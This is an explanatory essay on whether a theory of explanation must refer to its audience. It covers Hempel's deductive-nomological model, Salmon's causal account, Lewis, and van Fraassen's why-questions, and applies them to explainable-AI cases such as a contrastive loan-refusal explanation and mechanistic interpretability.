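# How Explanation Depends on Its Audience, and How It Differs from Explainable Information

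## What is being asked: facts that explain, theories that explain and people who explain

A philosophical theory of explanation is meant to distinguish explanations from other kinds of information, such as descriptions and predictions, and good explanations from bad ones. Philosophers disagree about whether such a theory has to mention the person who receives the explanation. On an audience-independent theory, whether one thing explains another depends on logic or the world, regardless of who is listening. On an explainee-centred theory, what counts as an explanation, or as a good one, depends on the recipient's questions, knowledge, abilities or purposes. The disagreement now matters in practice because engineers build software to explain the decisions of other software and need some way to tell when it has succeeded.

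Two of the standard terms come from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which began the modern discussion. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is the information offered to explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim took the explanandum to be a sentence describing the phenomenon and the explanans to be a set of sentences that account for it. Later writers often use "explanandum" for the phenomenon itself. The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person or system that receives it.

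A text can be accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. The encyclopedia's example is a bird guidebook, which describes a species without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does. People also use "explain" for saying what a word means or how to bake a pie. The classical theories left those uses aside and dealt with why things happen, such as why the dinosaurs died out or why a speeding driver crashed on an icy road.

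### One verb, three kinds of subject

Even within that narrower range, the verb "explains" takes different kinds of subject. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022), a paper on explainable AI in medicine, gives examples of three. A fact can explain something, as when a cold explains a sore throat. So can a theory or another representation, as when germ theory explains infections, and so can a person, as when a doctor explains how a vaccine works. Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates all three with one phenomenon, a teaspoon of salt that sinks in a beaker of water and will not dissolve. The fact that the water is saturated explains this, a solubility graph explains it, and a chemist explains it to an audience.

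Facts, theories and people can all be said to explain things, but the philosopher Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, argues that the word has a different sense in each case. He supports this by trying to join the subjects in one sentence. Jon, who teaches neuroscience, explains the action potential (the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell) to his class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains the action potential. Yet it makes no sense to say that Jon and the ions explain it together, because Jon is describing action potentials to students, while the ion flow produces them. Craver also lists a fourth subject, a mental representation, but concedes that this use sounds strained and that English speakers would normally talk of understanding instead.

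Jon's lecture can go wrong in several ways. He might teach, clearly and memorably, that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, and his students might repeat this faithfully in the exam. He might give a flawless account that presupposes things they have never learned. Or he might pitch the lecture perfectly to students who are thinking about the weekend. It is hard to say whether Jon has explained the action potential in these cases. Craver describes the black-hole case in two ways, first saying that Jon has explained the action potential but the explanation is false, and a few pages later that he has not explained it to the students at all.

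Which verdict seems right depends on which use of "explain" one takes to be basic. Craver starts from facts. He holds that lectures and models convey explanatory information only when they describe what in the world is responsible for the phenomenon, and that it makes sense to say some phenomena have explanations nobody will ever discover. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, start from representations. They hold that an explanation always represents things in the world, so the ions produce the pulse but are not an explanation of it. Potochnik starts from the person who explains, as do Nyrup and Robinson, and treats explaining primarily as communication.

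An account of explanation can start from facts, theories or people, but that choice does not settle whether the audience matters. Hempel and Oppenheim took explanations to be made of sentences, which people write and read, yet their test was logical and made no reference to a reader. It required the explanandum to follow from true premises, including a law of nature.

### Why this rather than that

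Many theories treat an explanation as an answer to a question, most often a why-question. Such questions usually imply a comparison. Nyrup and Robinson give the example "Why did you close the window?" If the speaker stresses "window", they want to know why you closed the window rather than, say, the door, and "The door was already shut" is a reasonable reply. If they stress "close", they want to know why you closed the window rather than leaving it open, and you might reply "I was cold". Neither reply answers the other question, although both questions use the same words about the same event. Philosophers call the alternatives implied by a question its contrast class.

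Bas van Fraassen built a formal theory of explanation around this feature of questions. But a contrast class alone gives the audience only a modest role. As Potochnik points out, someone who puts facts first can require the explanandum and the contrast to be fixed before asking which facts explain. The listener then chooses the question but has no say in what answers it.

### What a speaker does with a sentence

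If explaining is something that people do with words, it helps to separate the several things a speaker does at once, and the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin worked out the standard way to do this. Suppose a woman on the bank of a frozen lake calls to a skater, "The ice is thin." Uttering a sentence with that meaning, about that ice, is the locutionary act. In saying it she warns him, which is the illocutionary act. The words alone don't determine what she is doing with them, since the same sentence in a park keeper's daily log would be a plain report. By saying it she may get the skater to turn back, and producing such an effect on the hearer is a perlocutionary act. The effect may not be the one she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* notes that a warning about thin ice may also encourage someone to take the risk.

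In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin was most concerned to distinguish the illocutionary act from its effects. One grammatical sign of the difference is that a speaker can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but not "I convince you that". We can also establish that someone was arguing without finding out whether anyone was convinced. But Austin thought the hearer still mattered, because a speaker has warned an audience only if it hears the words and takes them as a warning. He called this condition "uptake". The woman's call is therefore a warning only if the skater understands it as one, though he may ignore it.

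Theories differ on which of these levels explaining belongs to, and Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, sort the main philosophical theories in this way. Some require only that the explainer state information of the right kind. Peter Achinstein's theory, which draws on Austin, makes explaining an illocutionary act that aims at understanding. Others define explaining by its effect on the explainee. Sovrano and Vitali describe the illocutionary act mainly in terms of the speaker's intention, whereas Austin stressed convention, meaning what an utterance counts as in the circumstances. The difference matters when the explainer is a computer program, because it is much easier to show that a program has produced a conventional form of words than that it intended anything.

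### Mary's loan

In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) describe a case that raises all of these issues. It uses a system that IBM designed to demonstrate its explanation software. A bank runs each loan application through an artificial neural network, a kind of model that learns patterns from examples. This one learned from anonymised applications by real homeowners seeking to borrow between $5,000 and $150,000 against their homes. The network predicts how risky each applicant is. It predicts "Bad" for a customer called Mary, and the bank turns her down.

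The network is a black-box model, which means people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily interpret the calculations in between. Engineers can get more useful information from such a model in several ways. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have to differ for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives an example that later papers often echo, in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000.

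*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) says that counterfactuals of this kind answer "why not" questions, so they include a contrast class. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the application rather than approving it. Engineers can establish what caused the decision inside the system by changing an input, running the system again and observing whether the decision changes. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) cautions that this may reveal nothing about causes outside the system, such as why people with a certain kind of credit history fail to repay.

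The bank in Mary's case uses a tool of this type, the Contrastive Explanations Method. Its output lists three factors, all of which would have to improve before she could expect approval:

| Factor | Mary's file | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of her accounts, in months | 73 | 80 |
| Percentage of her accounts that were never delinquent (behind on payments) | 87 | 89 |
| Months since the most recent credit inquiry, leaving out the last seven days | 0 | 2 |

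A credit inquiry is a request, usually from a lender, to see someone's credit file. The tool ranks this factor as the most important to improve.

Mary now knows what would have to be different, but she may have little idea how to bring it about. Sovrano and Vitali list how to do so among the questions the output leaves unanswered, along with why these changes are so important. The question of how is harder than it looks from the table. Two of the factors improve if she waits, because the average age of her accounts rises by a month every month as long as she opens and closes none. The percentage is harder to improve. Suppose Mary has fifteen accounts and was never behind on thirteen of them. To reach 89 per cent by adding accounts, she would need three new ones in good standing. These would lower the average age from 73 months to about 61, and applying for them would probably add new inquiries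 to her file.

Sovrano and Vitali, in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), use the same system to make a similar point about a customer whose main problem is the number of inquiries. A layperson who learns this still needs to know how to reduce the number, which inquiries count, and how "hard" inquiries, which lenders make when considering an application, differ from "soft" ones, such as checks on one's own file. The network contains none of this information, so no method of inspecting it could supply the answers.

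IBM's credit demonstration has three kinds of user, and *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) holds that different methods serve them best. A loan officer considering an applicant sees three earlier customers with similar records, all of whom defaulted. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), which reuses the case, gives data scientists general rules for how the system rates credit and customers the contrastive output. A person's existing beliefs also matter. In the loan example of *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), an applicant who expected a refusal would not need to ask why the bank refused, although she might still wonder whether its reasons were the ones she expected.

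This might show only that people want different explanations, or need more than one, so it does not establish that the audience decides what an explanation is. The harder question is whether Mary's having an explanation depends on Mary. A mortgage broker with an identical file could apply to the same bank, receive an identical page and see at once what to do, though Mary does not. On an audience-independent theory, the bank would have given both of them an explanation that only the broker could use. On an explainee-centred theory, the bank might have explained its decision to the broker but not yet to Mary.

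If it does depend on Mary, we also need to say what the tool's output is before anyone reads it. Sovrano and Vitali call it "explainable information", meaning information that someone could use to explain a thing but that nobody has yet selected and arranged for a particular person. They do not use this term consistently. In describing Mary's case, they call the output "contrastive explanatory information" in one place and treat it as the "initial explanation" in another. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) calls this kind of output both an "initial explanans" and a "static explanation". If the output is already an explanation, even a static one, then it is one whether or not Mary reads it.

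## The view that an explanation does not depend on its audience

Philosophers who think that the bank gave Mary and the mortgage broker the same explanation accept that people differ in what they can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an account, in the equations of general relativity, of why the sun deflects starlight. This account may enlighten a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. Hempel would have agreed, but he and later philosophers such as Wesley Salmon claimed that explanation has a core that one can describe without mentioning anyone's interests or beliefs.

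In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel granted that, in one ordinary sense, explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to them, so the same account may explain a fact to one listener and not to another. He set this sense aside because scientists want laws and theories whose support does not depend on who tests them, and they want explanations based on those laws to be objective in the same way. He wanted a concept of explanation like that of mathematical proof, since a proof that a student cannot understand is still a proof.

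### Deriving an event from laws

The concept he arrived at is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "having to do with laws"). Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduce it with a thermometer. If you plunge a mercury thermometer quickly into hot water, the mercury drops slightly before it climbs. The drop is puzzling, since mercury expands when it gets hotter. Their explanation combines statements about the particular case, which they label C, with general laws, which they label L, and derives from them a sentence E that describes the event. Set out in that notation, it runs roughly as follows:

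| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| C1 | The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. |
| C2 | Someone plunges it into hot water. |
| L1 | Glass and mercury both expand when their temperature rises. |
| L2 | For the same rise in temperature, mercury expands considerably more than glass. |
| L3 | Glass conducts heat poorly. |
| E | The mercury column drops briefly and then rises swiftly. |

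C1, C2 and L3 imply that the heat warms the glass first and reaches the mercury only after a delay. During the delay the glass expands (L1), which leaves more room inside the tube, so the mercury's surface drops. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass has (L2), so the column rises past its starting point. Someone who knew the conditions and the laws in advance could have predicted both movements. For Hempel, an explanation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

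Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The description of what is being explained must follow logically from the statements that explain it. Those statements must include general laws, and the derivation must depend on those laws. The explanatory statements must also be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation, and they must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim's defence of the last condition shows how little they wanted the definition to depend on people. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans. Under that weaker requirement, an account could be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next because of new evidence. They thought it more sensible to say that such an account had never been a correct explanation, however reasonable it had been to accept it.

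For Hempel and Oppenheim, the same derivation is a prediction if someone produces it before the event and an explanation if someone produces it afterwards. They described this difference as merely "pragmatic", meaning that it concerns the people who use the argument and does not affect its logic.

Most everyday explanations fall well short of the four conditions. People say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, without stating any law or enough of the conditions to predict the accident. Hempel and Oppenheim called such explanations incomplete. Sometimes the speaker has left out only what is obvious, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because somebody put it in hot tea. The view can therefore allow for different audiences, since how much a speaker can leave out depends on the listener even though the complete argument is the same for everyone.

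### A flagpole and a man who takes birth control pills

Some arguments meet the model's conditions but explain nothing. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the angle, or about 17.3 metres. This derivation explains why the shadow is that long. But one can also multiply the shadow's length by the tangent to derive the pole's height. The second derivation uses the same law and equally true premises, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

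Salmon supplied the other well-known case. Its premises are that all males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and that John Jones is a male who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises may well be true, and the first arguably qualifies as a law. But the pills don't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them. Salmon observed that an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation even though it does no harm in an argument.

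The obvious diagnosis is that both arguments miss the cause. The pole causes the shadow and the shadow does not cause the pole, while the pills cause nothing relevant in Jones's case. Many philosophers therefore stopped looking for the mark of explanation in the form of an argument and started looking for it in the causal structure of the world. (Van Fraassen, by contrast, traced the flagpole's asymmetry to the context of the question.)

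The pill case also gives one of the best arguments for keeping the audience out of a theory of explanation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, point out that learning that a man takes the pills could make his failure to become pregnant less surprising to someone with suitable background beliefs. A listener who knew little about human reproduction might accept the pills as the explanation. If the listener's reaction decided what counts as an explanation, the pills would then explain the outcome. It seems better to say that the listener is mistaken and that we need a standard independent of the listener.

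### Salmon's causal network

Salmon first tried to find that standard in statistics. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a group A if the probability of B given both A and C differs from the probability of B given A alone. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are not part of the explanation. They are part of it among women, because there they change the probability. But different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. Three events can show the same pattern of dependence whether one causes the other two or they form a chain, each causing the next.

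By 1984 Salmon had moved on to an account based on physical processes. In this account, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. If you scuff a baseball, the scuff travels with it. If you distort a moving shadow at one point, the distortion does not travel with it unless you keep intervening, so the shadow is not a causal process. Two causal processes interact when they meet and each changes the other, as when two cars collide and both are dented. For Salmon, explaining an event means tracing some of the processes and interactions that led to it or make it up. Harding and colleagues quote his 1977 summary, that explanations show how events "fit into the causal network of the world".

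This handles the shadow well but has trouble with the pills. When Jones swallows one, it dissolves and enters his bloodstream, which is a causal process but an irrelevant one. A billiard cue passes on both momentum and a smudge of chalk, and only the momentum affects where the ball goes. Salmon conceded in 1997 that an explanation needs statistical relevance as well as connecting processes. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the combination is enough. The whole dispute was about what the ball's path depends on, and neither Salmon nor his critics on this point had to ask who would be reading the explanation.

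### One causal history, many partial accounts

A causal network is much too large for anyone to describe in full, so a theory like Salmon's needs an account of what people are doing when they describe a small part of it. Peter Railton gave one in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that would set out the whole causal network leading to an event, with the mechanisms and laws at every step. Nobody writes such texts, but on Railton's account even a brief remark gives explanatory information if it reduces our uncertainty about what the ideal text contains.

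Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, reaches a similar position without requiring laws. He holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example, the causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car. Each of these has causes of its own, so the history also includes the driver's bad upbringing and the birth of the driver's grandmother. If one person says the tyre was the cause, another the drink and a third the upbringing, Lewis does not think they disagree about what the history contains, only about which part matters most for some purpose, such as finding someone to blame or something to fix.

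Information about a causal history need not name a cause. It may be abstract, as when someone says that a process involved feedback without knowing what produced the feedback. It may also be negative, as when a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, and we learn from the fact that this was a coincidence that the recent causal history contains no plot. Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history "the whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey all of it.

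An act of explaining can also disappoint because it tells people what they already know, tells them too little, or is put too badly to follow. Lewis responds that these faults are not specific to explanation and can spoil any attempt to inform someone about a large and complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes that explanation has no pragmatics of its own beyond the pragmatics of conversation in general. Hilton (1991) spells out the norms of conversation, which come from the philosopher Paul Grice. What a speaker says should be true, informative, relevant and clear. Describing to a commuter the one tram line she already takes every day breaks the norm of being informative, even though the description is accurate.

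In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens compares the conventions of scientific communication to the atmosphere through which astronomers look. An astronomer may have to study how the air distorts light, but only to see the stars more clearly. Harding and colleagues quote this comparison and use it against him. They suspect that much of what philosophers have attributed to explanation itself comes from the conventions of communication.

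Lewis's treatment fits Mary's loan quite well. The causal history of the refusal includes her recent credit inquiry, the structure of the network, the old applications on which engineers trained it and the bank's decision to use it. A data scientist may want to know about the training and Mary about her own file, and the same history can inform both. But Mary also wants to know how to avoid further inquiries, and that history doesn't include what she should do next. A defender of the view would presumably say that the bank has explained its decision and that Mary now needs advice.

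Lewis is less strict than Hempel about the word "explanation". He notes that people use it both for an act of explaining and for a piece of information that may never be part of such an act. He says we are equally happy to call poor information a bad explanation or no explanation, and he sees no need to choose. He does hold that neither the causal history nor the truth of a statement about it depends on the audience.

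### Explaining a complex model

People often say that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because accuracy tends to require complexity. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity makes a system harder to understand but no less explainable. If a result follows from a law and a set of observations, we can replace the law with a hundred narrower laws that together entail it. The derivation becomes longer and more tedious, but the result still follows, so on Hempel's model we still have an explanation. They argue that causal explanations also survive added complexity, because a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

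They illustrate this with a neural network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In a clinic it agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time across four categories of density. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, one would list the numbers that encode the image, the weights in the network (the values that training adjusts), the connections between its layers, and the rule that an image goes in the most probable category. The category then follows by calculation. For a causal explanation, one would instead follow the signals from node to node.

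This is rather generous to Hempel's model. The weights of one network are hardly a law like the thermal expansion of mercury, and Erasmus and colleagues call the premises about them only "law-like". They also hold that an explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still an explanation, which gives up much of what the John Jones example seemed to show. But the argument about complexity works for causal explanations too, so it does not depend on Hempel's model.

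The audience matters at the next stage, interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. For the mammogram, one might pick out the pixels that most affected the result. Whether this succeeds depends on the person, since an engineer may understand what a radiologist or a patient does not.

Some hold that an account that gives no understanding is not an explanation. Those who think an explanation does not depend on its audience reply that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting some further condition that depends on the person. Someone who fails to understand may therefore have the explanation but not meet the further condition. This position is coherent, but it does not refute the opposing one. A philosopher can agree that understanding requires an explanation and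 still insist that nothing counts as an explanation unless it can produce understanding.

### An objective target inside the network

A more recent defence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers in this field have something definite to find. They hold that a network that performs well on data it has never seen must have learned some structure. They use the term "ur-explanation" for an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure.

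A researcher's explanation is then faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the activations (the intermediate values) that the network computes at layer i, and let s<sub>i</sub> be the values that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that s<sub>i</sub> is close to x<sub>i</sub> at every layer. An explanation can therefore be wrong no matter how many people it satisfies, and even if it predicts the network's final outputs correctly. For example, two programs can sort a list of names alphabetically by different methods, and a description of one method would be false of the other program even if it predicted every result.

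Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the idea by extending a long-standing argument from philosophers that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well without being at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if networks predicted so well without structures that correspond to something in the world. This gives some reason to believe that the structures exist, but less reason to believe, as they also do, that each network has a unique ur-explanation.

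They accept that the best explanation of a network still depends on the concepts a person already has and on what that person wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to make crude adjustments. So the audience partly determines which faithful explanation is best, but whether an explanation is faithful depends on the network.

### A complete record that helps nobody

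The main difficulty for the view concerns the most complete explanations. For any neural network, engineers can record every calculation that leads from a given input to its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output, but is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* about giving someone the complete model and all its training data. This might be a complete explanation of how the model decides, but no human could comprehend it.

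This problem differs from the one about Mary and the broker, because if the bank printed out every multiplication behind the refusal, the broker would be as lost as Mary was. It is odd to call something the fullest explanation of an event if nobody would learn from it why the event happened, especially since Hempel himself said that explanations enable us to understand.

Railton and Lewis can reply that they never meant anyone to read the complete account. It determines which partial accounts are true, and people exchange the partial ones. Erasmus and colleagues can add that the purpose of interpretation is to turn an unmanageable explanation into a manageable one. These replies are fair, but what makes one true partial account more illuminating than another still depends on the audience.

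A stronger reply is that the complete record leaves out a fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container. A record of the path of each of its 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules would omit the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. This fact seems to be part of why the gas ends up at that pressure, and it is true whether or not anyone is interested in it. Strevens builds his theory around a similar idea, starting from a detailed causal account and removing whatever made no difference to the event. If the same could be done for a neural network, the result might be much shorter than the full record. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge researchers to look for something of this kind, the functional organisation of a trained system as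 a whole.

This largely answers the difficulty, because it explains what is wrong with the complete record without mentioning a reader. But people might still be unable to understand what remains once the irrelevant detail is removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people could understand it "explanatory optimism", and they present it as a conjecture without arguing for it. The conjecture matters a good deal to their own account, since they describe explanations as compressions that facilitate understanding, and a compression that nobody could understand would hardly qualify. Erasmus and colleagues could more easily accept that nobody could understand what remains, because on their view the network would still have an explanation.

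## The view that the audience fixes the question and the world fixes the answer

Some philosophers limit the audience's role in explanation to choosing the question, and hold that the correct answer depends on the facts. This view builds on the work of Sylvain Bromberger, who in the 1960s treated explanations as answers to why-questions. On his analysis, a why-question presupposes that what it asks about is true. If someone asks why a bridge collapsed and the bridge is still standing, we correct the questioner, because there is nothing to explain.

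Van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that Bromberger's analysis leaves too much out. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. Both questions presuppose that Adam ate the apple, so Bromberger's analysis cannot distinguish them. But "because he was hungry" answers only the second question, since another fruit would also have satisfied his hunger.

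Van Fraassen compares being an explanation to being a daughter. Every daughter is a woman, but she is a daughter because of her relation to somebody else. Similarly, every explanation is descriptive information, but it is an explanation because it answers a question. On his view, an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information needed to answer any request, but no why-question would ever arise for it, so its information would not by itself be an explanation. Forty years later, Sovrano and Vitali drew a similar distinction between explainable information and explanations.

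### A question in three parts

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where the letters stand for the following:

- The topic, P, is the proposition that the questioner wants explained, such as that Adam ate the apple.
- The contrast class, X, is a set of propositions containing P and the alternatives that the questioner has in mind.
- The relevance relation, R, settles what sort of fact would count as a reason.

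One of his examples shows why he needs R as well as X. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father presumably wants an answer like "We're expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears that he has caused a short circuit, the son's reply is what he needs. In both cases the father wants to know why the light is on rather than off, so only the relevance relation R has changed.

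A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer. Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to P and X. The question presupposes that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that at least one true proposition bears R to P and X. If a clerk had refused Mary's loan by pressing the wrong key, nothing in her file would be the reason, and the bank should correct her question instead of answering it.

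Here are two questions about Adam and two about Mary. For the last one, we assume that the bank approved Mary's brother, who applied on the same day as she did, with an equally recent credit inquiry but much older accounts.

| Topic | Alternative | Sort of reason wanted | Core of a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam ate the apple. | Adam ate a pear. | Circumstances | Eve offered him an apple. |
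| Adam ate the apple. | Adam gave it back to Eve. | Motive | He was hungry. |
| The bank refused Mary. | The bank approved Mary. | Facts in the credit files | She had a credit inquiry within the last month, and two other factors fell short. |
| The bank refused Mary. | The bank refused her brother. | Facts in the credit files | Her accounts are much newer than his. |

Mary's recent inquiry helps explain why the bank refused her rather than approving her, but it doesn't help explain why the bank refused her and not her brother, who also had a recent inquiry.

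A change of contrast can even leave a question with no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small proportion of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. If she asks just after discussing how everyone in his country club has had untreated syphilis, she wants to know why he has paresis when the other members do not, and doctors could not tell her.

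Contrasts and relevance relations also lead van Fraassen to disagree with Lewis about how different explanations of a car crash fit together. In a case he borrows from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at a bend. Lewis would treat these as compatible pieces of one causal history. Van Fraassen replies that they cannot simply be combined. The planner takes the brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and asks what would have happened with better brakes. One person cannot hold the same thing fixed and vary it at once. Van Fraassen seems right about the two lines of reasoning, but this does not show that either person is wrong about what happened.

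### How good an answer is

A direct answer may still be a poor one. Van Fraassen proposes judging it by how probable its core is, how strongly the core favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. He says he is less confident about this part of his theory.

The probability of the core depends on K, the body of theory and fact that people accept in the context. Favouring is harder to define. Someone who asks why P already knows that P is true, so given everything they know, its probability is 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen therefore uses only K(Q), a part of K that does not imply the topic. An answer favours the topic if adding it to K(Q) makes the topic stand out more from its alternatives.

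This can happen even if the topic becomes less probable. Suppose there are a thousand possibilities, and ten of them, including the topic, start with a probability of 9.9 per cent each. An answer lowers the topic to 9 per cent but spreads the other 91 per cent evenly over the remaining 999 possibilities, about 0.09 per cent each. The topic was one of ten equally likely candidates and is now about a hundred times as likely as any other.

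Van Fraassen compares answers using the example of a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. When the university rejects Janet, one possible answer to why is that she is a woman, and another is that she applied to history. Once we know that she applied to history, learning that she is a woman does not change the probability of her rejection. The fact about her department "screens off" the fact about her sex, so the department is the better answer.

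Van Fraassen says that neither he nor his predecessors can say much about how to choose K(Q), and he leaves the choice to the context. So the view that the audience fixes the question and the world fixes the answer does not quite fit his theory, because the context also affects how well an answer scores.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen thinks relevance relations can also account for the asymmetry in the flagpole case, where the pole's height explains the length of its shadow but the shadow does not explain the height. If the asymmetry comes from what people are asking for, a different context should sometimes reverse it. He tells a short story to show that this can happen.

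The narrator is having tea on a terrace in France with an old chevalier when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. The narrator asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor of his greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made it 175 feet high, and the shadow's length follows from that height, the sun's position and the laws of trigonometry. That night a housemaid gives the narrator another account. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved, and that it had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

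The housemaid's account seems to reverse the Chevalier's, using the shadow to explain the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, grant that she has explained the height, but deny that she has done so by reversing the original derivation. Her explanation relies on what the Chevalier wanted, what he knew about shadows, and the tendency of people to do what they think will get them what they want. If a neighbour had put up a barn on the day the builders finished and blocked the evening sun, the shadow would never have reached the terrace, but her explanation would be just as good, because the Chevalier's wish for a shadow explains the height, rather than the shadow itself.

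Van Fraassen more or less concedes this when he introduces the story, saying that the relevant factor in the second account is a person's desires. The story shows that one question can call for different sorts of reason, but not that a shadow's length can explain a height the way a height explains a shadow.

### How any truth could explain any other

The more serious objection in Kitcher and Salmon's paper, which Salmon reprinted in *Causality and Explanation*, concerns R. Van Fraassen calls it a relevance relation, but his formal definition places no limits on it. Kitcher and Salmon argue that the theory then lets almost anything explain almost anything. With an example added, their argument runs as follows:

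1. Take any two truths, such as that the bank refused Mary and that Paris is in France. Let the first be the topic, and let the alternative be that the bank approved her.
2. Define R as a relation that holds between the fact about Paris and this topic and contrast class, and between nothing else. Logic permits this, because a relation can be any set of pairs.
3. "Because Paris is in France" is now a direct answer to the question of why the bank refused Mary, and the only one.
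4. This answer would score badly, since the fact about Paris does not favour a refusal. So replace R with the relation that holds whenever a statement logically implies the topic, and give a longer answer: "Paris is in France; if Paris is in France, the bank refused Mary; and the bank did not approve her."
5. In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true. Every part of the longer answer is therefore true and follows from what we already know, so the answer gets full marks for probability.
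6. The answer also implies the topic and rules out the alternative, so it gets full marks for favouring, and no rival can beat it.

Nobody would ask such a question, but Kitcher and Salmon have a more natural example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day, and wants an answer in terms of astral influence. The answer truly describes the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth, and astronomers would accept it. Those positions don't affect the real chances of his dying on a given day, but an astrologer may believe that they do. If the probabilities in van Fraassen's scoring rules are the questioner's own, the answer may therefore favour the topic. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that the probabilities in these rules must have some connection with objective probabilities.

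They then use the same method to recreate the flagpole problem. Let R hold whenever one can derive the topic in Hempel's way without premises about anyone's psychology. The length of the tower's shadow is then a perfect answer to why the tower is as high as it is. Every asymmetry that was a problem for Hempel's model is also a problem for van Fraassen's.

Kitcher and Salmon think that van Fraassen has to choose. He can leave the relevance relation R unrestricted and accept that almost anything can explain almost anything, or he can say which relations are genuinely relevant, which requires solving the problems that Hempel and Salmon were working on. They recommend the second option. They regard his account of questions as the best available theory of the pragmatics of explanation, but they think it supplements the traditional theories rather than competing with them.

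### Limits drawn from accepted science

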